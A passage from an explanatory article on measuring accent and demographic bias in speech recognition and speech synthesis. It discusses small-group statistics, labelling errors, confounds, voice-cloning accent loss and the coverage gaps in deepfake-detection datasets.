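| Middle Eastern or North African | 17 | 2.1 | ±10.8 points |

(The margins again assume a standard deviation of 8 points between speakers.)

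The age bands are uneven too, with nearly half the speakers aged 31 to 45. If gender, age and ethnicity were unrelated, only two of the 56 combinations, Black women and Black men aged 31 to 45, would reach 35 speakers. Adding the three income bands and native or non-native speaker status would produce 336 combinations, with fewer than two people in each on average.

Small groups also inflate the most common summary of unfairness, the difference between the best and worst groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) explains that such measures ignore chance variation and so tend to overstate disparities, especially when some groups are tiny. If 56 groups of ten speakers all had the same true error rate, with a standard deviation of 8 points between speakers, the best and worst groups would typically differ by 11 or 12 points by chance alone.

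Ginjala and colleagues compared error rates by first language in Fair-Speech, including every language with at least 50 utterances. With one recogniser, the worst language had 15 times the error rate of the best. Since speakers in the dataset average 45 utterances, a language could qualify with only two speakers. The ratio may therefore reflect a few individuals more than speakers of French or Filipino in general.

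Leaving out the small groups makes the statistics more reliable, but *De-biasing "bias" measurement* objects that it excludes people who are often already marginalised. Herron and colleagues sometimes merge small groups into an "other" category, which is large enough to test but has little meaning. They also favour combining the age bands of middle-aged adults. This loses less useful information, because voices change little in middle age, and the difference between a speaker of 40 and one of 50 is unlikely to affect a recogniser much.

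### What if some labels are wrong?

Random mistakes in the labels make a gap look smaller. Take two groups of equal size with true error rates of 10% and 20%, and suppose that 90% of the labels in each group are right. The people labelled as belonging to the first group are then a mixture of 90% real members and 10% from the second group:

- measured rate for the first group: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%
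- measured rate for the second group: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19%

The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. If only 75% of the labels were right, it would shrink to 5, and if the labels were assigned at random, it would disappear.

Labeling errors hide more of the gap between groups when one group is a minority. If the second group makes up only a tenth of the speakers and 90% of the labels are right, half of the speakers labeled as belonging to it are from the majority. With true error rates of 10% for the majority and 20% for the minority, the measured rates are 10.1% and 15%, so the measured gap is about half the true one.

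Inferred labels can also be least accurate for the smallest groups. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) gives the example of BISG, a method that guesses people's ethnicity from their surname and address. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.61 and 0.77 for the two smallest groups and above 0.9 for all the others.

Labelling mistakes that are not random can make a gap look bigger. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows how this can happen when lenders' records lack race and an analyst guesses it from the applicant's neighbourhood. An accent classifier could cause the same problem. Suppose half of the Indian speakers in a test have strong accents and an error rate of 30%, while the other half have mild accents and a rate of 10%, the same as all the American speakers. The true rates are 20% for Indian speakers and 10% for American speakers. If the classifier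 labels the strong accents Indian but the mild ones American, the measured rates are 30% and 10%, so the gap doubles from 10 points to 20.

Self-reported labels avoid this problem, but they are still simplifications. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), which uses labels from Common Voice and the Speech Accent Archive, treats them as "operational groupings" and not as complete measurements of a speaker's identity or linguistic background.

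### Noise and wording

A comparison can go wrong even with perfect labels if the groups differ in some other way. Herron and colleagues advise researchers to check whether one group's recordings are noisier than another's. Aksënova and colleagues note that recording quality and background noise can vary between regions along with the make-up of the population.

Liu, Veliche and Peng simulated how easily this misleads a test. They gave two groups the same true error rate, then added a condition, which could be background noise, that raised errors by about 11%:

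| First group affected | Second group affected | Runs with a false "significant" gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 12.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 29.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 83.3% |

When the model accounted for the condition, the rate of false results fell to between 4.7% and 5.8%. This works only if researchers know which utterances the condition affects. Software can estimate noise from the audio, but researchers need another label for something like a speech impairment.

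Differences in wording can distort comparisons between groups in the same way. Herron and colleagues recommend checking whether the groups' sentences are equally complex, for example by measuring how predictable they are, as Koenecke and colleagues did. When Liu, Veliche and Peng allowed for the wording of the LibriSpeech sentences, the estimated gender gap shrank from 12% to 1% in one test set and from 28% to 19% in the other. These estimates are very uncertain because there were so few speakers, but they suggest that the books people read aloud accounted for some of the apparent gap.

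Whether to remove such differences depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to know if a recogniser has trouble with women's voices should compare women and men saying the same words in equally quiet rooms. A company that wants to know which customers its product serves badly should keep everyday noise and vocabulary in the test. If poorer customers have older phones and noisier homes, the recogniser will make more errors on their speech, and a test on matched recordings would not show this.

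### A second look at Fair-Speech

Herron and colleagues followed their own advice in testing three recognisers on Fair-Speech, after removing noisy recordings and extreme error rates. They first analysed each label separately, as Veliche and colleagues had, and found some odd results. The recognisers made more errors on people aged 31 to 45 than on any other age group, about twice as many on men as on women, and fewer on several groups of non-native speakers than on native speakers.

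Next, they compared groups that differed in only one label, such as women and men of the same age, ethnicity, income and first language. The overall gaps for age and gender disappeared, and income had no broad effect. The racial gap remained, with more errors for Black speakers than for otherwise similar groups and fewer for white speakers.

Ethnicity also helped explain the result for first language. Among native English speakers, Black speakers had unusually high error rates. They make up a large part of that group, so they raised its overall error rate above that of people who learned English later.

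The reanalysis is good evidence that the racial gap in Fair-Speech does not come from an imbalance in age, gender or income, but it does not show why the gap exists. Herron and colleagues found that the share of words missing from a standard English dictionary varied little between groups. This crude measure does not reflect grammar or how predictable a sentence is.

The evidence against a gender gap is weaker. Comparing only similar people leaves few speakers in each group, so a real difference could easily go undetected. The results also varied widely, with error rates much higher for women than for men in some combinations and much lower in others. Veliche and colleagues had estimated that men's error rate was 39% higher, using a model that accounted for differences between individual speakers. But as they describe it, the model considered one demographic label at a time, so some of the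 39% may reflect the large number of recordings by Black men.

Herron and colleagues also looked for the combination of labels with the most errors. For Whisper, it was a subgroup of Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders, although that ethnic category as a whole did much better than Black speakers. The category has only 22 people in the whole dataset, so any combination within it is tiny, and the researchers warn that such detailed comparisons carry a higher risk of false conclusions.

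### Who fills in the form?

In datasets with optional labels, researchers can compare only the speakers who chose to provide them. *Addressing Missing Exposures in Causal Inference* (2026), a guide for statisticians, explains that the labelled part of a dataset matches the whole when labels are missing completely at random, meaning that the chance of a missing label is unrelated to the speaker or the recording. If it is related to either, even a method designed to tolerate some errors in its statistical model generally does not protect against the resulting mismatch.

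Speakers who label their accent may well differ from those who don't in ways that affect error rates. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 volunteers with the same regional accent, half have a mild form and an error rate of 10%, and half have a strong form and a rate of 30%, so the true average is 20%. If 60% of the first half name their accent but only 20% of the second half do, perhaps because people have mocked them for it, the labelled speakers are 300 people with mild accents and 100 with strong ones. Their average error rate is 15%. If the rate for a standard accent is 10%, the test would show a gap of 5 percentage points instead of the true 10.

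Collecting more recordings in the same way would not help. The margin of error would shrink, but around the wrong number.

The labelled share of a dataset can be small. Of the roughly 16,400 Common Voice clips that Ginjala and colleagues used, only 2,333 (14%) belonged to the six accent groups they compared. The southern African group, listed as "African" in their tables, had 51 clips. The Artie Bias Corpus has a second layer of selection. Its makers, all native speakers of American English, discarded clips that they judged not to match the script. They rejected nine of the 33 clips with an "other" accent (27%) but only 9% of the American ones. They found no strong evidence of bias, and nine clips are too few to prove any. But removing speech that listeners find hard to follow could make a recogniser look fairer than it is.

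Fair-Speech has no missing labels because its paid participants supplied them all. It still represents only people who owned a suitable phone and were willing to record themselves for money.

In volunteer datasets, researchers can compare the error rate on clips that have an accent label with the rate on clips that don't, but few fairness tests report this. The check is simple because calculating an error rate requires a transcript but no speaker labels. If the rates were 8% and 14%, for example, the labelled speakers would clearly not be typical, and the gaps measured among them might not hold for everyone else. Similar rates would be reassuring, but they would not rule out differences between labelled and unlabelled speakers with a particular accent.

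## How do the gaps affect synthetic voices?

A speech recogniser trained on too little speech in an accent makes more errors on it. A synthesiser with the same gap can still produce clear speech, but in another accent. Word error rate (WER) doesn't detect this problem, and may even fall if recognisers handle the other accent well.

Five well-known open synthesis datasets differ greatly in how many voices they contain:

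| Dataset | Speakers | Hours | Accents | Speaker labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LJ Speech | 1 woman | 24 | One reader's | One voice, so few needed |
| VCTK | 109 | 44 | Various native English accents | Gender, age, accent |
| LibriTTS | 1,185 women, 1,271 men | 586 | Unknown | Gender |
| AISHELL-3 | 176 women, 42 men | 85 | Northern, southern and other Mandarin | Gender, age band, accent |
| KazakhTTS | 1 woman, 1 man | 93 | Unknown | Gender, age, work experience |

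Of the three English datasets, only VCTK has accent labels, and it averages 24 minutes of speech per person. AISHELL-3 has better labels than most, but 79% of its speakers are aged 16 to 25 and only eight are over 40.

Kazakh has more than 13 million speakers. For *KazakhTTS*, Mussakhojayeva, Janaliyeva and colleagues (2021) chose two professional narrators, aged 44 and 46, and told them to follow the standard rules of pronunciation. Transcribers then removed passages with "incorrect pronunciation". The team later asked the people who rated the synthetic speech where they had grown up, but the speaker file doesn't include this information for the narrators. *KazakhTTS2* (2022) expanded the dataset to 271 hours and five speakers.

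### Why do so many researchers use the same voices?

In *LibriTTS*, Zen, Dang and colleagues (2019) compared the public English datasets that synthesis researchers often used. One was too small for modern methods, and two with professional readers did not allow commercial use. LibriSpeech had plenty of speakers, but its audio quality was too low for good synthesis. VCTK and LJ Speech both had permissive licences, and VCTK offered studio recordings while LJ Speech offered many hours of one voice. The LibriTTS dataset then provided LibriSpeech's readers in better quality. *Review of end-to-end speech synthesis technology based on deep learning* (2021) gave VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS as its examples of free English data.

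Training methods also spread from popular datasets to new ones. Mussakhojayeva and colleagues adapted an existing LJ Speech training recipe, although it was tuned for about 24 hours of speech and their narrators had recorded 36 and 57 hours. Many new datasets also reuse LibriVox audiobooks, and *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) lists several datasets that improve the audiobooks' sound, punctuation or text.

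Quality checks may narrow the range of accents further. To make LibriTTS, Zen and colleagues ran a speech recogniser over the audiobooks and kept a sentence only if every word matched the text. This removed 30% of the sentences in the largest "clean" training portion and 38% in the "other" one. Readers whose accents the recogniser handled badly would have lost more sentences than average. Noise and misreadings also cause mismatches, and without accent labels nobody can tell how much of the loss accent caused.

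### How does a synthesiser learn an accent?

The synthesiser that accompanied *AISHELL-3* works in four steps:

1. A text encoder turns the written sentence into a series of numbers representing its sounds.
2. A speaker encoder turns a recording of the target speaker into a single list of numbers, called a speaker embedding. The developers had already trained this encoder to tell speakers apart, using 775,289 recordings from other Mandarin datasets.
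3. A decoder combines the two and predicts a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment.
4. A vocoder turns the spectrogram into audio.

During training, the program adjusts the text encoder and decoder to reduce this total:

loss = spectrogram error + stopping error − similarity of the speaker embeddings

The first term of the training loss compares the predicted spectrogram with the real recording, and the second penalises stopping too early or too late. The third rewards synthetic speech whose embedding resembles the real speaker's. No term measures accent separately, so the synthesiser can learn accent only from how people in the training data usually pronounce each sound and how pronunciation varies with the speaker embedding.

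To clone a new voice, the synthesiser has to infer the person's accent from the embedding. Suppose that 5% of the training speakers have a rare accent, and that embeddings like the new speaker's are four times as common among them as among everyone else. The share of training speakers with such an embedding who have the rare accent is:

(0.05 × 4) ÷ (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1) = 17%

The common pronunciation is therefore still the better guess, even though the embedding points towards the rare accent. If half the training speakers had the rare accent, the same embedding would make it 80% likely. (The numbers are invented, and a real synthesiser doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but training pushes its predictions in the same direction.)

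A clone of the voice of Folake, the hypothetical Nigerian in Glasgow, might therefore keep her pitch and tone but lose some of her Nigerian and Scottish vowels. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (Zhong, Ross and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "accent hallucination" for cloned speech whose accent differs from that of the original recording.

When software makes a cloned voice speak another language, the speaker's original accent often carries over. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Accent Analogy Guidance*, found that the usual ways of reducing this accent also make the clone sound less like the speaker. On one synthesiser, their method scored 0.29 for speaker similarity, compared with 0.02 for the usual adjustment at the same level of accent. Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, also describe voice and accent as hard to control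 separately.

### What do listeners think of synthetic accents?

Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, tested two commercial voice services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. In the first of two surveys, 250 people heard ready-made voices that the services listed under the listener's own broad accent. Without knowing this, they chose the accent they heard from five options. The table shows how often they agreed with the service's label:

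| Label given by the service | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Most listeners thought ElevenLabs' Australian, African and Indian voices were American or British. Ratings of how natural and clear the voices sounded did not differ significantly between accents, so those ratings alone would not have revealed the problem.

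Cloned voices did better. Another 250 people scored how well clones matched the speech style of the original recordings. Speechify averaged 69% and ElevenLabs 78.5%, with little variation between accents. This suggests that cloning doesn't always serve less common accents worse. However, "speech style" can include speed and pitch as well as accent, and the "African" group covered speakers from countries as different as Nigeria and Ethiopia.

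Michel and colleagues also cloned the voices of 26 people and interviewed them. Eight felt that Speechify had neutralised their accent, and five heard the wrong accent. Six thought ElevenLabs had exaggerated theirs or made it sound filtered. These results describe the services in 2024, and the researchers did not examine the companies' training data.

A later study, *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer difference between accents. Three commercial services cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 listeners judged AnyVoice and MiniMax clones to be less like the originals for accented speakers than for standard speakers. With ElevenLabs, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Listeners also found clones easier to understand than the original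 recordings, especially for accented speakers.

Both results would make sense if cloning moved accents towards the standard. But the accented recordings came from a collection of conversations and the standard ones from AISHELL-3, where people read aloud in a quiet room. Cloning may have made the speech less casual as well as less accented. Yang and colleagues also excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect region, who might have noticed different things.

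Zhong and colleagues did recruit listeners from the speakers' own regions. They cloned two Scottish and two Australian voices with two openly documented systems, F5-TTS and MaskGCT, and kept the ratings of 47 listeners. For comparison, a third system, SPARC, rebuilt each sentence from the speaker's own recording of it, which should preserve the accent. These are the average ratings for similarity of accent, where higher is closer:

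| Speaker | F5-TTS | MaskGCT | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish woman | 1.98 | 2.54 | 3.91 |
| Scottish man | 2.06 | 2.48 | 3.57 |
| Australian woman | 3.14 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Australian man | 2.81 | 3.16 | 3.10 |

Both cloning systems scored lower on the Scottish accents than on the Australian ones. The Scottish listeners gave SPARC higher ratings than the Australians did, so stricter judging alone doesn't explain the difference. There were only two voices per country, so the result may not apply to Scottish speakers in general. These listening studies show that accents get lost, but none of them varied the training data to test whether a shortage of recordings is the cause.

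Speakers may notice such changes more than strangers do. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which people told recordings of themselves from clones with 87% accuracy, relying mainly on accent, rhythm and intonation.

Automatic measures are a poor substitute for listeners in judging accents in synthetic voices. Yang and colleagues used five speaker-identification models to compare recordings with clones. After adjusting for the normal variation in each person's speech, they found no difference between standard and accented speakers, although listeners had heard one. Zhong and colleagues asked listeners to mark the parts of words where the accent sounded different. None of seven automatic measures had a correlation above 0.22 with the listeners' choices. The systems compared in *Pairwise Evaluation of Accent Similarity in Speech Synthesis* (2025) were tested with several kinds of listening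 test and automatic measure, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Labelling accents with a classifier

If a dataset has no accent labels, developers can add them with a classifier and train a synthesiser to follow written descriptions. *Natural language guidance of high-fidelity text-to-speech with synthetic annotations* (Lyth and King, 2024) did this with about 45,000 hours of English audiobooks from LibriVox. Lyth and King trained their accent classifier on EdAcc, VCTK and the accented English in VoxPopuli, which together cover 53 accents. The classifier was right 86% of the time on recordings held back from training.

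The two researchers then ran the classifier on the audiobooks. The datasets already had gender labels from another classifier, and other software measured pitch, speed and recording quality. A language model turned these labels into descriptions, such as one of "a woman with a deep voice speaking slowly" with a Hungarian accent. After training on the descriptions, the synthesiser could produce a voice from a similar description.

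The 86% figure doesn't show how accurate the audiobook labels were. The classifier learned from video calls, studio recordings and parliamentary speeches, and may have partly relied on differences in sound between those sources. Lyth and King spot-checked the labels, but the readers had never reported their accents, so there was nothing to check the whole collection against.

Lyth and King's synthesiser produced speech that a classifier assigned to the requested gender 94% of the time and to the requested accent 68% of the time. They suggest that wrong labels and the unequal amounts of each accent lowered the accent figure. Even 68% may be too high, because they used the same classifier to label the training data and to judge the results. If it consistently labelled Welsh accents as Irish, the synthesiser would learn to produce Welsh speech when asked for Irish, and the classifier would mark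 that speech as correct.

A listening test also suggests that some labels were wrong. Thirty native English speakers rated how well speech matched its description, and gave synthetic speech 3.88 out of 5 and real audiobook recordings 3.62. Lyth and King explain that the descriptions of some real recordings gave the wrong accent.

For *LibriTTS-P*, Kawamura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2024) had human annotators describe the voice of every speaker in an enhanced version of LibriTTS and used software to describe speaking style. Human descriptions may reflect how a voice sounds to listeners better than a classifier's labels do, but they are still inferred, because nobody asked the readers to describe themselves.

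### Can software produce an accent without recordings of it?

Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Accent Vector*, found a way to produce some second-language accents without any accented English. They started with XTTS, a synthesiser for 17 languages that takes a text, a voice sample and a language code. To create a Spanish accent in English, they trained it further on Spanish speech and text but set the language code to English. They then subtracted the original settings of the synthesiser from the new ones:

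accent vector = settings after Spanish training − original settings

Adding the whole vector to the original settings gives a strong accent, and adding half gives a milder one. The table shows how an accent classifier and 16 listeners judged the results. The word error rate (WER) is based on Whisper's transcripts.

| Accent in English | Classifier's probability for the accent, before → after | Listeners who identified it | WER |
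|---|---|---|---|
| British (England) | 23% → 57% | 78% | 5.5% |
| Hindi | 2% → 24% | 78% | 10.4% |
| Mandarin | 27% → 34% | 71% | 34.4% |
| French | 12% → 23% | 66% | 18.9% |
| Spanish | 16% → 40% | 54% | 17.3% |
| German | 14% → 27% | 54% | 11.0% |

Random guessing would have been right 14% of the time. The listeners could recognise the accents, but they all lived in the United States, so the test doesn't show whether Spanish or Indian speakers would find the accents convincing. Mandarin-accented speech had the most errors and the lowest rating for naturalness. Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute this partly to the large differences in rhythm and tone between Mandarin and English.

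The method still needs data from every group. The British accent required 8.9 hours of VCTK recordings of speakers from England. For Folake, a developer could use Yoruba recordings, but the result would imitate someone transferring Yoruba sounds into English, whereas she has spoken Nigerian English since childhood. Her mixture of accents would be even harder to reproduce. Lertpetchpun and colleagues combined pairs of accents, and when they mixed British with Spanish or Mandarin, the classifier detected more of the British accent but less of the other one than before.

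### Can anyone test deepfake detectors for bias?

Deepfake speech datasets combine real and synthetic recordings so that developers can train software to detect fakes. A biased detector could, for example, reject genuine callers to a bank because of their accent.

*Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) audits 39 such datasets. Only 19 (49%) gave speaker counts and labels for both women and men, and 25 contained a single language, usually English or Chinese. According to the audit, the datasets don't report accent, age, ethnicity or disability. If a detector wrongly flagged Scottish callers twice as often as American callers, testing it on these datasets would therefore not reveal the difference.

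Many of the datasets also share speakers, most often from LJ Speech, VCTK or the AISHELL series. Six of the 19 datasets with gender counts have either 107 speakers (46 men and 61 women) or 109 (47 and 62), so they probably contain nearly the same people from VCTK. A detector trained on one and tested on another may do well because it has already learned those voices. Staněk and colleagues could not measure the overlap exactly, because many datasets don't list their speakers.

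The audit slightly overstates the lack of age information. One of the 39 datasets is *SCDF* (Staněk, Srna and colleagues, 2025), which some of the same researchers built to test for bias. It has over 237,000 recordings in five languages, balanced between women and men and covering a wide range of ages. Staněk and colleagues found that detector performance differed significantly between groups of speakers. SCDF has only 50 speakers, an average of ten per language, which is too few for detailed comparisons within a language.

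### Is wider coverage worth the risk?

Better coverage would help people who want a synthetic voice that sounds like them, including those losing their voice to illness. Several of the people Michel and colleagues interviewed had never come across a synthetic voice with their accent. One Nigerian participant thought Nigerian voices would make the technology easier to understand in that region.

Better accent coverage would also help impostors. A clone that loses its owner's Scottish accent is less likely to fool the owner's family, so poor coverage accidentally protects some speakers. That protection is already weak, because eight of the 26 interviewees could not tell their ElevenLabs clone from their own recording, and a cloning system needs only a short sample, which a fraudster can take from a video. Leaving an accent out of open datasets makes legitimate synthetic voices worse for everyone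 who has that accent, but does little to stop a determined criminal with access to a good commercial service.

Stereotyping is a separate risk, because a synthesiser can offer an accent but represent it badly. An Indian participant avoided a voice assistant's only Indian accent because it sometimes felt as if "somebody's mocking you". According to research on synthesising a "gay voice" cited by Agnew and colleagues, leaving such voices out fails to represent people, but including them can encourage stereotypes and put the people who supply recordings at risk.

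Recording several speakers for each accent would make it less likely that one person's voice, or an exaggerated version of it, would represent a whole country. Dataset makers should also ask for separate consent to voice cloning, since someone may be happy to help software understand their accent but not to let strangers speak in their voice. Users also need to be able to choose whether a clone reduces their accent. A few interviewees liked how polished and less accented the Speechify version sounded, and said they might use a clone for professional purposes such as presentations, but reducing accents by default removes part of other people's voices without their consent.
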